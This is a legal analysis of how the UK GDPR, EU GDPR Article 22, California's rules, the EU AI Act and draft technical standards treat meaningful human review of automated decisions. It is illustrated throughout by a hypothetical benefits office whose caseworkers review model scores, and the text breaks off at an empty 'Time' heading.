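The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

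The amended British text, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It does not define "meaningful", and its only instruction is to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can specify by regulation whether a given kind of involvement is meaningful, and could use this power to decide whether a 76-second review counts.

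The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the details. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and the guidance was still a draft in August, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it as the clearest available signal of the regulator's thinking. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

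California put its criteria into binding rules, issued by the state's privacy agency. They regulate technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not cover public bodies, so they would not bind the benefits office, but their definition is a useful comparison.

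| Element | UK statute | ICO draft guidance | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not specified | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision |
| Material to review | Not specified | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision |
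| Power | Not specified | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that review |
| Timing | "In the taking of the decision" | Before the decision applies to the person, while a change is still possible | No separate rule |
| Effect | Not specified | Review at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome" | Not specified |
| Profiling | Must be considered | Must be critically assessed | No separate rule |

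California's wording better covers information that the model never received. Suppose an applicant encloses an employer's letter explaining the gap in the wage records, but the model cannot read letters. A reviewer in California would have to consider the letter if it was relevant. The ICO's criteria for involvement refer to the data on which the decision was based, which might not include the letter. Its criteria for intervention cover new evidence from the applicant, but intervention comes after the office has refused the claim.

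The ICO is stricter about effect and coverage. It wants reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision about a person, and says ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because they miss some decisions. It also says designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In one of its examples, a system makes solely automated decisions by profiling people to work out whether they are entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. By contrast, a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then issues a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved.

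The rule on spot checks could awkwardly favor brief reviews of every claim over thorough reviews of a sample. If the benefits office thoroughly reviewed a random 100 claims, the other 900 decisions would still be solely automated, however much the office learned about the model. It would have a better chance of staying outside the rules on solely automated decisions if it reviewed all 1,000 claims for 76 seconds each.

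### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when organisations may make them. It would also have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The rewrite would have kept the word "solely", so it would not have settled how much a reviewer must do.

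The proposal then lost support among governments. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the compromise because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By March, the EU had separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the package because their deadlines were urgent (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Those amendments became law in July without changing Article 22.

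The February draft was a negotiating text and did not commit the Council or the European Parliament, so the Commission's version could return. The existing Article 22 continues to apply unless both institutions adopt an amendment.

### Three caseworkers

Suppose one of the caseworkers at the benefits office changes 1 score in 200. With a 5% error rate, about 10 of those 200 scores are wrong, so at least 9 errors go uncorrected. This suggests the caseworker is rubber-stamping the scores, but the rate of changes alone doesn't prove it. A perfect reviewer would change just as few if the model were wrong only once in 200 cases. The caseworker might also be reading every file carefully and missing errors that are hard to see.

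The ICO's 2019 position covers this case fairly well. Data Protection Report summarises it as a warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. The office would have a decent defence if the caseworker left notes on the other 199 files, such as which payslip they checked or why an odd address didn't matter. If it has only a log of 199 clicks, it would be in much the same position as Uber.

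A second caseworker reads only the score. This person may have full authority to change it but has no basis for doing so, and therefore fails both the European authorities' test and California's definition. Easy access to the file makes no difference if the caseworker never opens it. The office may well be more at fault than the caseworker, particularly if its software puts the score on one screen and the evidence on five others.

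A third caseworker decides each claim from the file and sees the score afterwards. At that point the decision is not based on automated processing at all, so this is the safest arrangement under Article 22. Its safety depends on what happens when the caseworker and the score disagree. If the caseworker can review the claim and keep the original decision, the score is a second opinion. If the office requires the caseworker to adopt the score, the score determines the outcome of every claim on which they differ, and those are the only claims where the choice between them affects the outcome. A softer rule could have nearly the same effect, such as requiring a written justification only for departing from the score.

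Even this caseworker has only 76 seconds per claim. A decision made that quickly can still be a human decision, because the legal test is who makes it and how.

### Whether the test rewards nominal review

Adding a person can take a decision out of Article 22, so critics argue that organisations have reason to add the cheapest person who will suffice. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, makes a related complaint about human intervention after an automated decision, arguing that it is unclear whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic, with little power to correct anything.

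Organisations appear to describe their systems in ways that keep them outside the rule. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. This inference is too generous, because the legal test requires *meaningful* involvement, which the same document finds organisations implement inconsistently. It also reports that 84% of organisations adopting AI say they check its outputs, and 67% say they do significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and Uber also described its own reviews as manual investigations.

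The usual reply is that courts look at whether human involvement is meaningful, and two cases support this. In SCHUFA, the court treated a score as the decision even though a bank acted on it afterwards. In the Amsterdam appeal, the court discounted the work of a whole risk team. An organisation that adds a sham reviewer therefore takes a real legal risk.

But courts can only review the cases that reach them. The Uber drivers had a union's support and still lost on this point the first time. The complaint that led to the 2026 fine dates from 2020. A benefits applicant may not know a model was involved, and would have trouble finding out how long a caseworker spent on the file.

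The reply also doesn't address reviews that are genuine but poor. If the three caseworkers opened every file, thought about it for 76 seconds, and had full authority to change the score, but missed 40 of the 50 errors, they would probably still count as meaningfully involved, since none of these rulings sets a minimum accuracy. The applicants would lose the right to human intervention under Article 22 and, on the Amsterdam court's reading, the right to an explanation of the model. They might still have an ordinary appeal under benefits law, but someone refused a loan or a job might have nothing comparable.

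Now suppose the office automates its decisions openly, as British law often permits, and saves its caseworkers for people who object. If the model refuses 200 claims a day and 20 of those applicants ask for a review, the caseworkers have 63 minutes for each, enough to read the employer's letter and phone the employer. This would be far better for those 20 people, but worse for anyone who was wrongly refused and didn't know how to object or was too ill to. Some applicants would also wait longer for their money, because the ICO's draft allows a month for a response and up to two more in complex cases.

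Neither arrangement is clearly better for applicants overall, but the law gives them rights to explanation and review under only one. Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive for nominal human review by extending these rights to any significant decision in which a model played a substantial part, even if a person was also involved.

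## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The benefits office can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a caseworker takes a real part in each decision, but this does not exempt it from the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used. The Act's oversight rules will therefore apply to the office's model from December 2027, regardless of how many claims the caseworkers decide themselves.

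Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 sets out what deployers must do when using these systems.

### Design, aim and division of labour

The first paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. A provider could meet this requirement even if a buyer never assigns anyone to oversee the system. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis from a Polish law firm, adds that other software may help the overseer, as long as a person remains aware of what the system is doing.

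Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as record-keeping and transparency. Griesel and Matschak read the requirements as cumulative, so a provider cannot skip oversight because it has done well on the others. They find it unclear whether exceeding the minimum on the other requirements would justify lighter oversight, as the expert group suggested in 2019.

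The benefits model produces 50 wrong scores a day, and those that lead to a wrongful refusal clearly fall within this aim. A score that wrongly approves a claim costs the state money, but it doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights until the office demands the money back. An office could probably concentrate its oversight on refusals and still serve the purpose of Article 14.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build a screen that shows an applicant's payslips next to the score, and rely on the office to give caseworkers time to read them. Griesel and Matschak point out that choosing the wrong measures directly weakens the deployer's ability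 to oversee the system. Yet the provider only has to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect from the deployer, and Griesel and Matschak think a provider could do this without investigating anything.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance.
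- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first ability is weaker than the Commission proposed. According to Griesel and Matschak, the 2021 draft required overseers to understand the system fully, while Parliament asked for sufficient understanding because nobody could fully understand some systems. The final text requires them to "properly understand" what is relevant. A caseworker probably doesn't need to know how the model computes a score, but does need to know that the model cannot read an employer's letter.

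The second ability concerns automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for why the Act mentions only this one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the rule as a duty to display a notice. For example, the benefits model's login page might carry the line "Scores can be wrong", which caseworkers would soon stop noticing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight and a provider therefore has to check whether its awareness measures work.

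A cautious provider might also overcorrect by designing the system to warn that its output may be wrong, which could lead overseers to overturn good decisions. Suppose the caseworkers see a warning on every claim, catch all 50 errors, and also overturn one in ten of the 950 correct scores. The office would make 95 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as if it had followed the model. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's exclusive focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as humans keep the power to decide.

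If the power to override means that someone must be able to reverse the output of every high-risk system, the Act in effect bans systems whose outputs are irreversible, such as some in critical infrastructure. *In Principle* avoids this result by reading the power to reverse an output and the power not to use the system as alternatives. When an output can't be reversed, someone must be able to decide beforehand not to use the system.

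Parliament also wanted an exception to the stop button requirement for cases where human interference would increase the risks. Griesel and Matschak regret that the exception was left out of the final Act, since switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. The Act partly addresses this concern by requiring that the stop procedure let the system halt "in a safe state".

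### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces on a camera feed with those in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great damage in these areas, and the Commission insisted in 2021 that AI should never decide alone in them. Another rule, described on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, partly makes up for this exemption. It covers systems that identify people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. Law enforcement authorities may not take a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position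 based solely on such a system's output. One officer's check would presumably satisfy this rule.

### Whether a person must take each decision

Outside biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to take or approve every decision for which an organisation uses a high-risk system. Readers who take the phrase "human in the loop" strictly may think it does. A Verfassungsblog post, for example, describes EU regulation as consistently inserting humans "in the loop" and discusses the AI Act as one instance, though it uses the phrase broadly enough to include supervision. The 2020 White Paper had listed prior human validation as one form of oversight, but Griesel and Matschak note that the legislators did not require it and left open whether anyone has to watch the system in real time.

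*In Principle* finds that the Act requires a human in the loop in only two cases: remote biometric identification and assessing whether someone is likely to commit a crime. In the second case, Article 5 allows certain systems only if they support a human assessment. For other high-risk systems, the paper concludes that the need for a human in the loop depends on whether anyone can undo the output.

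Its example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so a person should examine each case before the removal takes effect. If the output is reversible, In Principle considers it acceptable to review decisions afterwards and only when the affected person objects, and it recommends periodically testing a sample of the decisions nobody objected to.

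On this reading, the benefits office could let the model decide all 1,000 claims and keep its caseworkers for objections and samples, if a refusal counts as reversible. An authority that considered what applicants lose while they wait might reject this and expect a caseworker to see each refusal before it goes out. *In Principle* offers its conclusions as only one possible interpretation of the Act, and no court has yet applied Article 14 to such a system.

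A deployer may choose the stricter arrangement. *Judges-in-the-loop?* discusses how courts might make judges responsible for oversight by having them review each output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it.

The Act doesn't specify who must make the decision, but that doesn't permit the benefits office to automate it, because the GDPR also applies. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The office could have trained overseers, a working override and a stop button, and still need a law that authorises automated refusals.

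### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support is the most promising of these requirements for the caseworkers, since it could include time, a second opinion and a manager who doesn't count overrides against them, but the Act does not define the term.

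The Act never states outright that a deployer must have its systems overseen, which *In Principle* calls an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26 only determines who should perform oversight if the deployer decides to have any. The deployer also remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and it could cite this freedom to defend almost any staffing level.

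In Principle nevertheless concludes that deployers have a duty to oversee. The Act's recitals treat oversight as necessary to reduce risk. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to set out the oversight measures, and the deployer must follow the instructions. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional.

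A reluctant deployer can draw one counterargument from the drafting history. Griesel and Matschak report that Parliament proposed explicitly requiring deployers to implement and resource oversight, but that this wording failed in the negotiations. The final text kept most of the proposal's conditions on the people involved, so the failure is weak evidence that legislators wanted to make oversight voluntary. *In Principle* makes the stronger argument, although a single sentence in the Act would have settled the question.

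The instructions for use could make a vague duty precise. Suppose the provider of the benefits model wrote that a caseworker needs ten minutes per claim. The office would have to follow that instruction, and 1,000 claims would take 10,000 minutes, or a full working day for 24 caseworkers. The provider would probably lose the sale to a competitor whose instructions recommend "adequate time".

Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. For example, a caseworker might notice that the model keeps rejecting claims from seasonal workers who are entitled to benefits. If the office concluded that this might present such a risk, it would have to suspend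 the model, leaving three people to process 1,000 claims a day by hand. The rule protects applicants, but it also gives an understaffed office a strong reason to avoid looking for problems.

The office has two further duties that help people outside it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and it must tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The second duty covers systems that only assist, so the office cannot avoid it by having a caseworker sign each claim.

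### Impact assessments and fines

Public bodies such as the benefits office must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must describe, including the process in which they will use the system, how often and for how long they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how, and the arrangements for complaints. The assessment must also describe how they will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use. The office must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts change.

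At this point, an authority could discover that three people are reviewing 1,000 claims a day. However, Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures and does not expressly require the caseload or evidence that the measures work. The office could accurately write that "trained caseworkers review all scores and can override them" without mentioning the caseload.

myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists a penalty of €15 million or 3% of global turnover for breaches of Article 14, and Standard Intelligence gives the same maximum for deployers under Article 26. These fines are less of a threat to a public body, such as a benefits office, than to the company that sold it the model, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined. In Principle notes that a market surveillance authority can also order the withdrawal of a system that presents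 a risk and does not comply with the Act, a power that could matter more in practice than the fines.

### What the text leaves open

An official at the benefits office could not work out from all these provisions how many caseworkers to hire. The table lists the main gaps.

| Question | What the Act provides | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors must overseers catch? | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks | No rule on whether catching 10 of the 50 errors is enough |
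| How many errors may they add? | Nothing specific | No limit on correct scores that caseworkers wrongly overturn |
| How many cases may one person handle? | "Necessary support" for overseers | About 333 claims per caseworker per day, with no maximum |
| How much time is enough? | Measures that match the risks, autonomy and context | No rule that permits or forbids 76 seconds |
| How many overseers are needed, and may they be outsiders? | Requirements for their competence, training and authority | No rule against using one caseworker or an outside contractor |
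| Must they act before a decision takes effect? | Effective oversight while the system is in use | Unclear for refusals that the office can later reverse |
| Who proves that oversight is effective, and how? | Providers and deployers must comply with their own duties | No prescribed test with real caseworkers |

The last row matters most, because a reliable test of effectiveness would make most of the other gaps harmless. If the office had to show that its caseworkers find 45 of 50 planted errors, nobody would need to regulate how many minutes they spend on each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

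Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a failure would be hard to prove afterwards. Automation bias is a tendency, which one bad decision rarely demonstrates. A caseworker who approved a wrongful refusal may have trusted the score too much, misread a payslip or been interrupted by a phone call. Re-creating the work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. At the benefits office, the logs might show 333 decisions in seven hours and no overrides since March. An expert could testify that these conditions encourage automation bias, but an applicant would still have trouble showing that it caused their refusal.

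People may not agree on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target, but selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. An overseer might reasonably judge the process fair, and in any case has to apply EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on such statistics. Unless people agree on which decisions are errors, nobody can calculate how many the overseer missed.

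Further guidance and a new European standard may narrow some gaps. According to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the Commission's May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the compliance duties will follow. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the forthcoming standard will offer methods for turning Article 14 into engineering and governance measures.

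### Where human review lightens other duties

In two places, the Act relaxes a requirement if a person reviews something. The first is in Article 6(3), which lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list. Addleshaw Goddard summarises the four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
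- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It performs a preparatory task.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider makes this assessment itself, before the system goes on the market, and that no authority checks it in advance. They also point out that the Act sets no standard for the human in the third ground. A person who has finished an assessment and then sees a machine disagree may defer to it too easily. The Act's provision on this automation bias applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover exempted ones, even though the third ground relies on the human not deferring too easily. They propose allowing the exemption only if the provider has checked its system against the automation bias rule.

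The benefits model almost certainly cannot use this exemption. Burns Media notes that it is unavailable to any system that profiles people, and a model that evaluates applicants' finances to decide their eligibility is profiling them. The exemption is more relevant to smaller tools around the model. Suppose the office bought a program that compares finished decisions with earlier ones and flags unusual results, without profiling anyone. The provider could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by specifying that a caseworker reviews each flag, but in practice caseworkers might change their decision every time a flag appears.

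Human review also matters under Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2026. It requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Paul Weiss notes that text is exempt if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes responsibility for it. If the benefits office used AI to write a public notice about new eligibility rules, it would have to label the notice unless someone at the office had reviewed it and the office took editorial responsibility.

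The European Commission (2026) has issued final guidelines on this article. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that they require substantive review, not a cursory check, and that the exemption lapses if AI materially changes the text after a person has approved it. PPC Land puts the maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules at 3% of turnover.

Both exemptions give organisations a reason to add a reviewer, much as the word "solely" does in the GDPR. This can be useful, since an official who reads the notice carefully may catch a wrong income limit, which would help readers more than a label. But the organisation benefits as soon as it can claim that a review took place, even if the review was poor, and readers cannot tell from an unlabelled notice how carefully anyone checked it. The incentive is stronger under Article 6(3), because avoiding all the high-risk duties is worth far more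 to a provider than leaving out one line of text.

### Whether the wording is too open

Scholars began to criticise the oversight rules while the Act was still a proposal. *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) examines what people are supposed to oversee, when and by whom. It identifies gaps and unclear points in the rules and warns against placing too much trust in providers to secure the means of oversight. Legislators later strengthened deployers' obligations by moving the requirements for competence, training and authority from the recitals into a binding article.

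Laux and Ruschemeier show that the Act assigns the duty on automation bias to the provider, although the deployer controls several likely causes of that bias, such as workload, training and the social environment. The provider of a benefits model, for example, can redesign the screen but can't hire another caseworker. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty into the deployer's obligation to provide competence, training and support. That would be sensible, but a deployer can't be sure that a court would agree.

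Another criticism is that the Act expects too much of the people who oversee AI systems. The Verfassungsblog post argues that the Act assumes "almost superhuman capacities", because the same person has to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposal, called for Article 14 to acknowledge that people often have difficulty judging algorithmic recommendations, and for empirical tests of whether oversight can prevent harm. The final article mentions automation bias but does not require such tests.

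Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) presents the work of the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who analyses Article 14 in terms of the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Fink argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can give those affected an "ear" by listening to their side. She also warns against relaxing other safeguards because a human is present. If Fink is right, much of paragraph 4 concerns a task that suits people badly. The benefits office might get more from its caseworkers by having them talk to applicants who face a refusal than by having them look for 50 errors among 1,000 scores. The Act would allow this, since a caseworker can override the system after learning something from an applicant, but it doesn't require anyone to speak to applicants.

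Griesel and Matschak raise the broadest objection. They think the Act gives providers and deployers the greatest possible leeway, and call it "more than questionable" whether this is appropriate for systems that the Act itself classifies as high-risk.

There is a serious case for Article 14's open wording, since any single figure would be wrong for most of the systems it covers. Ten minutes per decision would be generous for a simple benefit claim and useless during surgery. Laux and Ruschemeier, who are otherwise critical, accept that prescribing specific measures in advance for every use could miss important features of the context. Research on how people work with AI is also changing, and a statute is hard to amend. They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that the requirement can develop with the evidence. *In Principle* argues that open terms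 such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" allow lighter monitoring of less risky systems, but warns against using them to excuse missing oversight. It favours slowing down systems whose speed makes real oversight impossible.

This defence is a convincing argument against putting one number in Article 14, but a much less convincing reason to let each deployer choose a number without justifying it. Griesel and Matschak cite a European Law Institute proposal for rules on the frequency and scope of human involvement in certain sectors, which would avoid setting a single figure for everyone. A more modest step might not need new legislation. Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template for the impact assessment, and the template could ask how many cases each overseer handles in a day and how the deployer knows that this is manageable. The benefits office would then have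 to report its figure of 333 and explain how it knows an overseer can manage that many.

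## What technical standards and official guidance add to the EU AI Act

Technical standards and official guidance can go into more detail than a statute, so they could fill the AI Act's gaps on error rates, workload, time and proof. The most important candidate is prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is preparing it at the Commission's request. In February 2026, VDE, a German engineering association, still described a single planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but by the summer human oversight had become a separate part.

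### The draft standard on human oversight

DIN, the German standards institute, offers the table of contents of its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for free but charges at least €105.20 for the full text. The headings identify the draft's topics, and the page numbers give some idea of how much space each gets, but neither shows what the draft requires.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's consultation page, describes the draft as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft therefore mainly addresses the provider of the benefits model, not the office that uses it.

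The draft starts with risk management, under headings that cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. For the benefits model, a provider might consider a gap in someone's wage records leading to a wrongful refusal. If refusal letters go out at six o'clock, a caseworker has until then to stop a wrongful one. After that, the office would need to correct the decision before the applicant's rent is due.

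Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with a car that brakes before its driver could react. The heading does not show whether the provider must then slow the system down, add other safeguards or only document the problem. The next heading is "Overload and conflict". Four other headings begin on the same page, so this clause can take up only part of a page.

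The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories. At the benefits office, they might look like this:

- **Retrospective review:** a supervisor reads a sample of last week's refusals.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the software holds a claim and calls a caseworker when the score conflicts with a payslip.
- **Continuous monitoring:** someone watches the day's results and notices that refusals have doubled since the morning.

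No heading outside the part on biometric identification mentions a person approving each decision in advance. This fits the view that Article 14 generally doesn't require such approval, although the text under the headings could call for it in some cases.

A separate group of clauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk". These limits might stop a provider from selling a weak model and relying on the deployer's caseworkers to catch its mistakes.

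The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The Act mentions only awareness, so a duty to test would go beyond it. But the testing clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure.

The draft also has separate clauses for four functions that let a person intervene. In ordinary usage, a caseworker would *disregard* a score by deciding the claim without it, *override* it by turning a proposed refusal into a payment, and *reverse* it by undoing a refusal already in effect. A *safe state* might mean that the model stops and all new claims wait for manual processing. The draft may define these terms differently.

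More than two pages cover remote biometric identification, under headings that include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent, and reviewers' competence. Independence matters because the Act requires two people to verify a match separately. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten.

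### From draft to presumption of conformity

BSI published its edition on 30 July 2026 and DIN published its own on 7 August, with a public enquiry open until 7 October. DIN's entry lists the text as a draft and gives no result for the enquiry or any later vote.

CEN and CENELEC must first finish and publish the standard. The European Commission then reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Only citation creates the presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows the draft today does not yet have it. An annex to the standard will show which of the Act's requirements each clause covers.

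The companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. At the same pace, the oversight standard would appear around the end of July 2027. The Commission would then have only about four months to review and cite it before the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027.

### Guidance from other bodies

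Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers the advice closest to the benefits office's situation. Its non-binding guideline of 10 December 2025 is meant to help organisations until the harmonised standards arrive. One of the guideline's two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid families should receive. AESIA wants a public official to validate each proposal, because the decision affects families seriously and doesn't have to be immediate.

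AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It advises against letting decisions take effect and reviewing them later, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This advice is stricter than Article 14 and gives retrospective review a much smaller role than the draft standard appears to. The advice also conflicts with AESIA's remark that reviewing every action is often impossible at high volumes. A provider that follows the finished standard might therefore sell a system designed for later review to a Spanish office, even though Spain's national agency recommends prior approval.

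The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch paper, *Human oversight* (2025), focuses more on the overseers' work. It questions the assumptions that operators can do the task and will have "fitting intentions". For example, a caseworker whose bonus depends on closing claims may understand the model and still have a reason to agree with it. The paper recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions and enough time for review. The Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, so the paper is only advice for a national benefits office.

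ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC DIS 42105, 2025) covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, in all types of organisation. It could therefore apply directly to the benefits office, whereas the European draft focuses on providers. A 12-week ballot on the ISO/IEC draft opened on 24 November 2025. The free description gives the draft's scope but not its recommendations, and DIN sells the full text from €74.40.

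Even a finished ISO/IEC standard would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission examined another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, and found that its concept of risk and its objectives differed too much from the Act's. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard on quality management.

The Commission's own guidance on the high-risk duties, including those of deployers under Article 26, is still to come.

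### Error rate

The public material, including AESIA's guideline, sets no maximum number of errors for the benefits office. If the European draft sets one, it would be in the paid text, perhaps under the heading on residual risk.

The logging draft helps determine which errors matter. Its free sample defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, a definition taken from the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228. The interference can be economic, and it counts even if the person is unaware of it. A wrongful refusal could therefore count as harm to an applicant who never learns that a model was involved. The risk-management draft was not final either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the committee completed a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry.

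AESIA wants the officials who grant aid to see how accurate the system's predictions have been and how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics. This would at least help the benefits office learn its error rate. The office might then discover that 5% of scores are wrong and that most of the errors affect seasonal workers, but it would still have to decide whether this is acceptable.

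### Workload

The European Commission's rules for reviewing standards make a limit on caseload unlikely, even under the draft's heading on overload, where it would seem to fit best. The Commission describes the checklist it will use in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an organisation's competence or resources. A clause limiting each caseworker to 40 claims a day would concern the office's resources, so it would probably fail this test.

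The draft's heading on the competence of biometric reviewers also fits poorly with this criterion, although the clause may specify only what providers must put in their instructions.

A standard could address workload through requirements for the product. For example, it could require the software to warn a supervisor when someone closes more than 20 claims an hour. It could also require the provider to test how many claims a person can review properly and include the result in the instructions for use, which the office must follow.

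The Data Protection Supervisor can recommend fair working conditions because its paper is guidance, not a product standard. Langer and colleagues mention maximum durations for oversight tasks as one possible item on a compliance checklist, but they warn that such a list could be extended indefinitely. AESIA gives no figure for workload, and its advice to validate each claim would increase the workload of an office that had planned to review only a sample.

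### Time

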